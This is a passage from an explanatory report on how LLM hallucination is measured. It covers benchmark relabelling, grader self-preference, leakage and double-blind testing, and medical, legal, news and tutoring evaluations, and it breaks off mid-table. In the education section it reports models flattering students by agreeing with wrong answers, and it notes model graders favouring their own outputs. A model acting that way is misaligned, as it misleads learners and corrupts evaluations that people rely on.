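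Human labels can also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, May 2026) re-examined two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each summary contained a hallucination. When the two models and the original label did not all agree, two people reviewed the case and chose a new label.

| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
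|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 235 | 1,600 |
| Disputed cases re-judged | 41 of 41 | 100 of 242 |
| Original labels overturned | 22 | 78 |
| Changed to "hallucinated" | 16 | 56 |
| Changed to "consistent" | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5 Mini's accuracy | 86.0% → 90.2% | 88.7% → about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy | 87.7% → 96.2% | 86.9% → about 90.7% |

On QAGS-C, Gemini's apparent error rate fell from 12.3% to 3.8%, so most of its supposed mistakes were disputed cases that were resolved in its favor. The later SummEval figures are partly extrapolated and look too low, because the 100 new labels alone would raise Gemini's accuracy by 4.5 points, more than the 3.8 points reported.

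However, the procedure favoured the models. The two reviewers, who also wrote the study, saw each model's explanation and the words it had marked. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* notes that showing people a grader's verdict makes them more likely to agree with it. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the case was decided by a majority vote of five labels, two of which came from the models.

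The reviewers initially agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. If each reviewer flagged hallucinations at about the rate found in the final labels, kappa was only about 0.57 for both sets. Some label changes may also reflect SummEval's strict rule, which counts a summary as hallucinated unless all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. The study is good evidence that disputed labels need rechecking, but weaker evidence that the models were right in each case. A better test would hide the models' verdicts from the reviewers.

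### Shared mistakes and favouritism

Model graders can also make the same mistakes. In 84 of the cases that Atasoy and colleagues re-judged, both models disagreed with the original label. The reviewers agreed with the original label in 14 of them, so two models from different companies had made the same mistake. Adding a second model grader would not have caught these errors. The study could not find errors that both models shared with the original label, because nobody re-judged the undisputed summaries.

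A grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. If both learned the same false date from their training text, a grader that relies only on its training will accept it. Giving the grader a reference answer or a source reduces this risk.

A grader may also prefer answers written in its own style. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who helped to popularise model graders in 2023, compared which answer in a pair models and people preferred. GPT-4 favoured its own answers about 10% more than people did, and Claude v1 favoured its own about 25% more, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. The researchers considered the data too limited to show that models generally favour their own answers.

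More recent tests give mixed results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* found that its grader was no more lenient towards a model from the same company than towards three others. But the grader was checking titles against a catalogue, so the models' style could have had little effect on its judgments.

Fiedler's results show why unequal accuracy alone does not prove favouritism. For the biology questions, the table gives sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a score on which 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

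| Grader | Marking Gemma 3 | Marking Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The Gemma grader was much less accurate on answers from its own model family. But the Mistral grader was also less accurate on Gemma 3's answers, so they may have been harder to mark.

### Faulty, ambiguous and saturated questions

A wrong answer key penalises models that get the question right. In one 25-question test on long documents, Artificial Analysis had to correct the answer keys for two questions, or 8% of the test. Ambiguous questions can similarly penalise a model for a reasonable answer that the key doesn't allow. A correct key can also go out of date when an office-holder or a regulation changes.

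These faults matter more as models improve. If 3% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time scores 97%, and one that reproduces the faulty keys can score higher. Checking the questions that the best models fail finds faults efficiently, but checking only those would miss any wrong keys that the models happen to match.

A test is saturated when the leading models answer nearly everything correctly. Suppose two models score 90% and 95% on 1,000 questions, and both get the same 500 easy ones right. Without the easy questions, they would score 80% and 90%. The gap doubles, although neither model has changed and the difference still comes from the same questions. A drop in scores after easy questions are removed, as in AA-Omniscience version 1.1, doesn't mean that the models got worse.

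### Leakage and double-blind testing

Leakage happens when test questions enter a model's training data, so the model may reproduce answers it has already seen. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence that this is common. Xu, Wang, Fan and Liu (2024) found strong signs of leakage in about half of 31 models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that leakage inflates scores more when more material has leaked and when the model is larger.

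Comparing scores on public and private questions can reveal leakage. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared them for 86 models on AA-Omniscience. The two sets of net scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. The correlation alone would not rule out leakage, because it would be just as high if every model gained ten points on the public questions. The average difference is better evidence against leakage, which should have raised the public scores. However, the average could still hide a small gain for a few models, and the comparison does not cover models trained later.

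Private questions can also leak. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator normally has to send the questions there. The developer may promise not to store them, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model, but few developers are willing to do that.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids this choice. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the evaluator can't see the model and Google can't see the questions. The test runs in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the hardware encrypts. Trask and colleagues describe the main steps:

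1. Each side checks a signed digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave.
2. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions.
3. Each side reviews and approves the code that will run, although some parts may be hidden.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite run with the nonprofit's PySyft software. AVERI, an evaluation institute, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The prompts tested for harmful content, not hallucination, but the method would work equally well for a closed-book quiz. It would be harder to use with a chatbot that searches the web, because the search queries would have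 to leave the enclave where the test runs.

The pilot still required trust. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together to break it. Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, and its services also signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI knew and accepted that the evaluators could not inspect all of the code that ran the model. Keeping the questions secret also makes faulty ones harder to find, because fewer people can check them.

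### Confidence intervals and repeated runs

A score depends partly on which questions are in the test and partly on random variation between runs. Repeating the same questions reduces only the effect of the random variation.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares copies of the same model on different hosting services. One of its three tests has 25 questions about long documents. The company raised the number of runs from 10 to 25, corrected two faulty answer keys and updated the grader. The average 95% confidence interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. An interval's width is normally inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so the extra runs alone would have narrowed it to about ±3.0 (4.7 × √(10/25)). The rest of the improvement probably came from the other changes or from chance.

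These intervals measure how much the score varies across repeated runs of the same 25 questions. That is reasonable for comparing hosting services, but it does not show how well a model would do on other long documents. A model that always got the same 70% of the questions right would have an interval of zero width, yet as an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions, its score would have a margin of about ±18 points.

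The index also shows that a model's score can depend on its host. Of 103 hosted copies, 24 scored significantly below Artificial Analysis' own copy of the same model. One host's limit on output length often cut GLM-5.3 off before it reached an answer. That host's copy scored 7.6% on a science test, compared with 63.6% for Artificial Analysis' own copy.

Comparisons are more precise when two models answer the same questions. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 820. If the evaluator treats these as separate samples, the difference is 2 points, give or take 3.4, which could easily be chance. If the evaluator instead compares the models question by question and finds that only B was right on 40 questions and only A was right on 20, the margin shrinks to ±1.5 points and the difference is statistically significant.

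### When questions matter more than models

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (September 2026), Tang, Li and colleagues gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models and scored each response for hallucination and for imagination, which they define as new content that the prompt permits. Among the 58 models with complete results, the choice of prompt explained 74.5% of the variance in imagination scores, and the choice of model explained 0.41%. These figures seem to suggest that ranking models by imagination means very little, but they don't cover the hallucination scores.

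The prompts' large share does not by itself make a ranking unreliable. If all models answer the same prompts, a difficult prompt lowers everyone's score and the effect largely cancels out. The other 25.09% of the variance comes from chance and from models doing better on some prompts than on others. This does affect a ranking, but averaging over many prompts reduces it. Tang and colleagues measure reliability as the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. For 80 shared prompts, it is

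$$\frac{0.41}{0.41 + 25.09/80} \approx 0.57.$$

If the models had answered different prompts, differences in difficulty would not cancel out, and the reliability would be much lower:

$$\frac{0.41}{0.41 + (74.5+25.09)/80} \approx 0.25.$$

A reliability of 0.57 is still too low for a detailed ranking. Tang and colleagues found a significant difference in imagination for only 54 of 1,653 pairs of models, and for none when they ignored that the models had answered the same prompts. They warn against ranking individual models by these scores. By the first formula, about 550 shared prompts would raise the reliability to 0.9, although the prompts would still account for most of the variance.

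The hallucination scores were more reliable, at 0.77 for shared prompts and 0.66 for different ones. The prompts explained about 39% of the variance in these scores and the models about 2.4%, calculated by working backwards through the same formulas. These shares depend on how varied the prompts and models are, so they do not carry over to other benchmarks.

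## Adapting an evaluation to medicine, law and news

A general benchmark can rank models, but a hospital, law firm or newsroom has to decide whether one product is good enough for one job. Evaluators who want to inform that decision keep the basic method of checking output against a reference and counting errors. They then change some or all of the following:

| | General test | Test for a profession |
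|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Quiz questions, public articles | Consultations, case files, questions from the public |
| Reference | Encyclopedia, web search, stored answer | The authority that the profession itself accepts |
| Graders | Crowd workers or a model | Doctors, lawyers or journalists, or a model that applies their criteria |
| Errors | Each counts once | Each counts according to the harm it could do |
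| Omissions | Often ignored | Counted |
| Result | A score for ranking | A score and a threshold for acceptable use |

The right source to check an output against depends on the task as well as the profession. In medicine, an evaluation should compare a consultation note with what the patient and doctor said, even if the patient misremembered a dose, but compare treatment advice with the medical evidence. In law, the correct answer also depends on the place and the date, because rules differ between jurisdictions and a higher court can overturn them.

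Omissions matter because they can affect what professionals do. A note that omits a penicillin allergy could score 100% on the faithfulness ratio and still endanger the patient.

### How weighting by harm can reverse a ranking

Suppose two systems each write 100 consultation notes, and doctors classify each error as minor, such as a misspelt street name, or major, such as a wrong dose.

| System | Minor errors | Major errors | Total | Total if a major error counts ten times |
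|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 2 | 40 | 58 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 15 | 87 |

B makes far fewer errors, but A does better if major errors count ten times as much as others. If a major error has weight $w$, A's total is $38+2w$ and B's is $7+8w$, so A does better whenever $w$ is above about 5.2. Evaluators have to choose $w$ themselves, preferably before seeing the results, because it can't be derived from the data. Readers need the unweighted counts to check how much the ranking depends on that choice.

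Weights also let small improvements offset serious faults. If a wrong dose counts ten times as much as a misspelling, a developer who removed eleven misspellings could add a wrong dose and still improve the score. A threshold such as "no major errors" prevents this, but testing it takes a large sample. If doctors find no major error in 100 notes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 notes without a major error.

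### Clinical notes checked by doctors

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied software that turns consultation transcripts into doctors' notes. They all worked for Tortus AI, which develops such software. They ran 18 experiments, most of which tried a different prompt or workflow with GPT-4. Each experiment used 25 transcripts, nearly all from mock primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes.

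Fifty doctors took part. Two of them checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support counted as a hallucination, of one of four kinds (the examples here are invented):

| Kind | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The note orders an X-ray that nobody mentioned | 82 |
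| Negation | The note says "no fever" when the patient reported one | 56 |
| Contextual | The note mixes advice about a sore knee into the plan for a cough | 33 |
| Causality | The note blames the cough on new tablets, though nobody suggested a cause | 20 |

They sorted omissions by what was missing: details of the current problem, the patient's background (including medicines and allergies), or the explanation and plan.

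Of the 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 transcript sentences. These percentages understate how much more common omissions were, because they have different denominators. The average note had 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions, or about nine omissions for every hallucinated sentence.

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By this definition, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major, so they concluded that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%). A test for hallucinations alone would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

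They then rated the risk from major errors with a method adapted from the rules for medical devices. One five-level scale covers the harm an error could do and the number of patients affected, so a single death ranks below several. Another covers likelihood, from under 1% to over 90%. A grid combines the two into a level of risk. The "medium" likelihood band runs from 10% to 60%, so one system could make an error six times as often as another and get the same likelihood rating.

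Counting omissions changed which set-up looked best. The table shows the two that made the fewest errors, each over 25 notes.

| | Experiment 8 | Experiment 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 1 | 2 |
| Major omissions | 10 | 0 |
| Minor omissions | 74 | 54 |

Experiment 8 had one fewer major hallucination, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experiment 11 had two major errors in total, compared with 11.

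The overall hallucination rate of 1.47% combines results from different experiments, so it isn't the rate for any one product. One failed experiment, in which the model listed the facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The 450 notes also appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison.

That comparison is relevant to the stronger claim that the best set-ups made fewer errors than people do. The claim relies on an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. When Asgari and colleagues used their own method on the clinicians' notes, they found slightly more hallucinations than in the model's notes but fewer omissions. Since most major errors in their study were omissions, it is unclear which notes would be safer.

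Few researchers assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%.

### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests health advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote a list of marking criteria for each conversation, and a model decides which criteria an answer meets. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score is the total earned divided by the total positive points available.

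Suppose a user writes that their father's face has drooped and he can't lift one arm, which suggests a stroke. An invented rubric might read:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 |
| Tells the user to note when the symptoms began | 5 |
| Explains the warning signs of a stroke | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin before a scan has ruled out bleeding | −8 |

The maximum score is 18 points. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance gets 10 points, or 56%. An answer that meets all four criteria also gets 10 points (10 + 5 + 3 − 8), although its advice about aspirin could be dangerous. The rubric penalises both omissions and harm, but points for good advice can offset the penalty for harmful advice.

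At launch, OpenAI's o3 led with 60%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. Both models now have several successors, so these 2025 figures are not a guide to current products. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average. Models were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

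### Commercial legal research tools

By 2024 the two main US legal research companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, were selling chatbots that searched their own databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance so that they couldn't select questions by their results:

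- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exams.
- 70 depended on the court or the date.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They labeled refusals and correct answers without citations incomplete. An accurate response had to be correct and cite law that applied. This is stricter than requiring a response to be faithful to the documents the search finds. Lexis+ AI, for example, described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law and linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but the Supreme Court had abandoned the test in 2022.

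The table gives shares of all questions, except for the last column, which leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | about 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate over all questions. But a lawyer who got a complete response from Ask Practical Law AI was more than twice as likely to be misled as one who got a complete response from Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error.

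The causes differed too. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found a relevant case but misread it, sometimes reporting the opposite of what the court had decided.

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product to test because it searches practice guides rather than case law. The company's case-law tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, had not been generally available to researchers. Magesh and colleagues ran their questions on it between 23 and 27 May. A 30 May update to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary for general readers, added the results. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask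 Practical Law AI.

The questions may have been harder than a lawyer's usual ones, but Magesh and colleagues say they were testing whether search had eliminated hallucinations, as the companies claimed, not estimating the rate in everyday use. Only the companies know what their customers ask. The test is good evidence against the claim that the tools are "hallucination-free", and a second grader's labels agreed well with the originals (kappa 0.77). A law firm can't use the results to predict how many errors to expect, especially now, since the companies were already changing the tools during the study.

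### No credit for a material hallucination

Legal AI has since moved from answering questions to drafting whole documents. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in 2026. Each task gives the model a client's file to search before it writes. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task about a fictional $458 million takeover of a software company. The model must read eight major contracts and other papers, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft a memorandum for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion.

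Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of law. Under the first version, which it introduced in July in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), 13 of 28 models completed no tasks. But a rubric mainly lists what a document should contain, and nobody can list every falsehood a model might add. A memorandum could therefore meet all 57 criteria and still describe a clause that doesn't exist.

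Version 1.1 closes this gap by checking each document for hallucinations against the task's source files. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations strongly affect which work lawyers prefer. The benchmark grades each hallucination as material or minor. A material hallucination would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and a single one reduces the task's score to zero. Minor hallucinations are real errors that are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, and they don't change the score.

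Three model graders from different companies apply the rubric. If $j_t$ of them find that the work on task $t$ meets every criterion, and $m_t$ is the number of material hallucinations, then the score over $N$ tasks is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{j_t}{3}\cdot\mathbb{1}[m_t=0].$$

The results in early December 2026 show how far this can move a model:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
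|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (High) | 92.5% | 0.03 | 13.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the top 15, but ranked tenth. If its material hallucinations were scattered at random, only about 19% of its tasks would be free of them, compared with 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra. They probably cluster in certain tasks, which would leave more than 19% free of them.

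A score from 120 tasks has a margin of roughly 7 points at this level, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. Muse Spark and GPT-6.2 Astra (High) are about five tasks apart. The rule also depends heavily on the graders, since a sound document would lose all credit if a grader wrongly flagged even one material hallucination.

Scores from different versions can't be compared. Claude Fable 5 led the July version with 14.2%, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now scores 7.2%, but the tasks, criteria, graders and scoring rule have all changed. Vals AI, another testing company, runs Harvey's benchmark with Harvey's own tools and warns that its results can't be compared with those from Artificial Analysis.

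### Why court cases don't give an error rate

The best-known legal hallucinations are the invented cases that lawyers and litigants have cited in court. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of judges' decisions about them. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* puts the total at about 712 worldwide, about 90% of them from 2025. In April 2026, law professor Harry Surden said that US federal courts alone had at least 1,000 incidents on record (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

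These counts don't give an error rate, which would require the total number of filings written with AI, including those with sound citations. They also leave out invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about. One decision may concern a single false citation or dozens.

An invented example shows how misleading a trend in such counts can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
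|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of those that lead to a decision | 20% | 40% |
| Decisions in the database | 20 | 400 |

The number of decisions could rise twentyfold while the error rate halves. Something like this could be happening, because AI use in court is spreading quickly. In November 2026, Stanford HAI listed research by Daniel Ho, who co-wrote *Hallucination-Free?*, on civil lawsuits filed that year in two Californian counties. More than a third of the lawsuits, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. This is a first step towards a denominator for the error rate, though signs of AI use don't prove it, and they don't show whether anyone checked the citations.

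The database is still useful for other questions. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used it to study which lawyers get caught.

### AI answers about the news, judged by journalists

The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

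The journalists judged each answer on five criteria:

- Accuracy: are the facts right, and do direct quotations match their source?
- Sourcing: do the sources that the assistant provides support its claims?
- Opinion and fact: is it clear which is which?
- Editorialisation: does the answer add a point of view and attribute it to the broadcaster?
- Context: does a reader who isn't an expert get enough information to understand the answer?

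For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. They judged each answer against the facts on the day it was given, so an assistant didn't lose marks if the story later changed.

EBU (2025) led its press release with the finding that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. When lesser issues were included, the figure was 81%. The table gives the share of each assistant's answers with a significant issue. The accuracy column excludes quotations, which the journalists rated separately.

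| Assistant | Any criterion | Accuracy | Sourcing | Context | Opinion and fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% | 6% |

Gemini was by far the worst overall, yet it had the fewest significant errors of fact. Its total came mostly from sourcing, where an answer with no direct sources counted as a significant issue. A broadcaster might reasonably treat that as serious, because readers can't check such an answer and may blame the broadcaster for its mistakes. A reader who cares most about factual accuracy would rank the assistants differently. Gemini loses some of its advantage when quotations count, because it had significant problems with them in 59 of the 290 answers that contained any (20%), the highest share of the four assistants.

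Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. An average over 30 questions therefore depends on how many concern disputed or fast-moving stories.

This also complicates the evidence of improvement. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. But the organisers of the second round had to choose questions further in advance, so the questions were less likely to cover developing stories. The drop may therefore reflect easier questions rather than better assistants.

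The results are less typical of ordinary use because each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the block for the test. As a quality check, teams at each broadcaster reviewed every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, which would remove false alarms but not reveal errors the journalist had missed.

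Some journalists said they needed several hours to check one answer, so repeating the evaluation for each new model would take a lot of work. All four assistants have changed since mid-2025, so the percentages describe versions people no longer use.

The BBC and EBU set no threshold for acceptable use, and ask what level of performance would be "good enough". They accept that news organisations make the same kinds of errors, but point out that these organisations have ways of correcting them. The journalists rated only the assistants' answers. If they had also rated human-written answers, mixed in with the others and marked by the same rules, readers could compare the 45% figure with a newsroom's rate.

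## Education: testing AI tutors, feedback and marking

Pupils are less able to check an AI answer than a lawyer, who can look up the case it cites, because judging an explanation takes knowledge they are still acquiring. Evaluators therefore can't count on pupils to catch false statements. Because a tutor can teach badly without saying anything false, evaluators also have to look for errors that a fact-check would miss.

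*EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up themselves, describes several such errors. In a missed error, the pupil writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot replies that this is exactly right. In a false error, the pupil gives a valid proof and the chatbot rejects it because it differs from the model answer. A chatbot may also start explaining before finding out what the pupil tried, or pitch the explanation at the wrong level. Even when everything it says is true, it may give away the solution or teach a method that the curriculum doesn't use.

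Learners find it especially hard to notice when a model misses an error, according to research cited in *Beyond Correctness* (2025). A pupil told that a wrong answer is right has no reason to check it, unlike one told that a right answer is wrong. Models are also prone to this mistake because they tend to agree with the user. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) describes a test of five models in a simulated educational setting. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by as much when the student mentioned the right one.

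The general kinds of hallucination also apply to AI feedback. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) points out that feedback can misread the student's work, contradict itself or state false facts about the subject. Misreading the work is a failure of faithfulness, because the student's answer is the supplied document.

### One wrong sum and three replies

Suppose a pupil adds the numerators, then the denominators, and writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The tutor is instructed to help without giving the answer. The table shows scores for three invented replies, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

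| Reply | Factual accuracy | Diagnosis | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Not quite. 1/2 is 3/6 and 1/3 is 2/6, so the answer is 5/6." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B. "Nearly. 5 is the right common denominator, but you forgot to change the numerators. Try that." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C. "You added the tops and then the bottoms. Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? Could that be right?" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A method that checks atomic claims would give A and C the same perfect score, even though A doesn't mention what the pupil did wrong and leaves the pupil nothing to work out. B sounds more like a teacher than A, but it describes a mistake the pupil didn't make and directs them to look for fifths.

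The score for guidance also depends on the pupil. Reply C works only if the pupil can compare 2/5 with 1/2. A fourth reply might teach cross-multiplication, which gives 5/6 but skips equivalent fractions, which may be what the lesson is meant to teach. A grader would have to check that reply against the curriculum as well as the mathematics.

### MRBench: eight questions about a tutor's reply

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, a benchmark of 192 maths dialogues that stop just after a pupil has made a mistake or shown confusion. Sixty come from real online tutoring, and in the other 132 a human tutor talked to a language model playing the pupil. The benchmark includes 1,596 replies that continue these dialogues, written by seven models, expert tutors and, for the 60 real dialogues, novice tutors.

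Four annotators labelled each reply on eight dimensions, usually as "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The table shows the percentage of replies that received the desired label on five of these dimensions. The other three are coherence, tone and whether the reply sounds human.

| Tutor | Identifies the mistake | Locates it | Withholds the answer | Gives correct, relevant guidance | Makes the next step clear |
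|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 74 |
| Gemini | 63 | 40 | 68 | 38 | 43 |
| Expert tutor | 76 | 63 | 91 | 67 | 76 |
| Novice tutor | 43 | 17 | 80 | 12 | 2 |

GPT-4 tied for the best score at finding mistakes but gave away the answer in 47% of its replies. Maurya and colleagues call it a good question-answering system but a relatively poor tutor. All these models are now old, but the method is still in use.

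Five of the seven models scored higher than the expert tutors at identifying mistakes, but this may reflect the labelling more than the experts' ability. Annotators could judge only the text of a reply, and a tutor who asks an open question may have noticed the mistake without mentioning it. The annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science, and Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience. Agreement between annotators was good (Cohen's kappa 0.71), but people with similar backgrounds can agree on a judgment that teachers would dispute.

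MRBench does not score factual accuracy separately and counts it only as part of guidance. A reply with a false explanation can therefore get the same label as one with no explanation, although the false one could do more harm. None of its eight dimensions covers the curriculum.

### BEA 2025: can software do the grading?

Human labels are expensive, so Maurya and colleagues also tried two language models as graders. On most dimensions, the models' labels correlated negatively with the human ones. The following year, some of the same researchers ran a contest to find better automatic graders. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which more than 50 teams entered. The teams received 2,476 labelled replies to develop their programs and then had to predict the labels of 1,547 others.

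The main metric was macro F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for "yes", "to some extent" and "no", so a program can't score well by ignoring the rarer labels. The last column shows the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common label.

| Dimension | Best macro F1 | Best accuracy | Accuracy of the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 71.8 | 88.0% | 73.6% |
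| Locates the mistake | 59.8 | 76.8% | 58.1% |
| Provides guidance | 58.3 | 70.5% | 53.1% |
| Makes the next step clear | 70.9 | 75.6% | 49.2% |

Even the best program mislabelled about three in ten replies for guidance, arguably the dimension that matters most to a pupil. Some of these errors may come from the labels themselves, which are open to dispute in the dialogue that the most teams got wrong. In it, a family of seven shares 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies. The pupil works out that each person would get 6, 9 and 3, but rejects this because the three numbers differ. GPT-4's reply confirmed the numbers and explained that they didn't have to match, but the annotators recorded that it had not identified the mistake. They credited the expert tutor with locating the mistake for replying that the answer should be 18, the total number of desserts per person.

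In the contest's fifth task, programs had to identify which of nine tutors wrote each reply, and the best program reached a macro F1 of 97. Removing tutors' names from replies therefore doesn't guarantee blind grading, because a model grader might recognise the style of its own model family.

### Solving a problem and teaching it

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that are good at maths are also good at teaching it. Some of its seven tasks have a definite answer. For example, the model may have to solve a problem, decide whether a pupil's solution is correct or find the solution's first wrong step. In other tasks, the model writes the tutor's next message.

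A small reward model grades those messages. Macina and colleagues trained it on pairs of replies in which one had more of the features they wanted, such as a guiding question, and the other had fewer or gave away part of the solution. It scores each reply, and a model's win rate is the share of its replies that score higher than the human teacher's. On 482 test pairs, the reward model rated an expert's reply above a novice's 84% of the time, while general-purpose model graders did so less than 70% of the time.

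| Model | Solves the problem | Finds the first wrong step | Win rate against teachers | Win rate, longer dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 41% | 64% | 45% |
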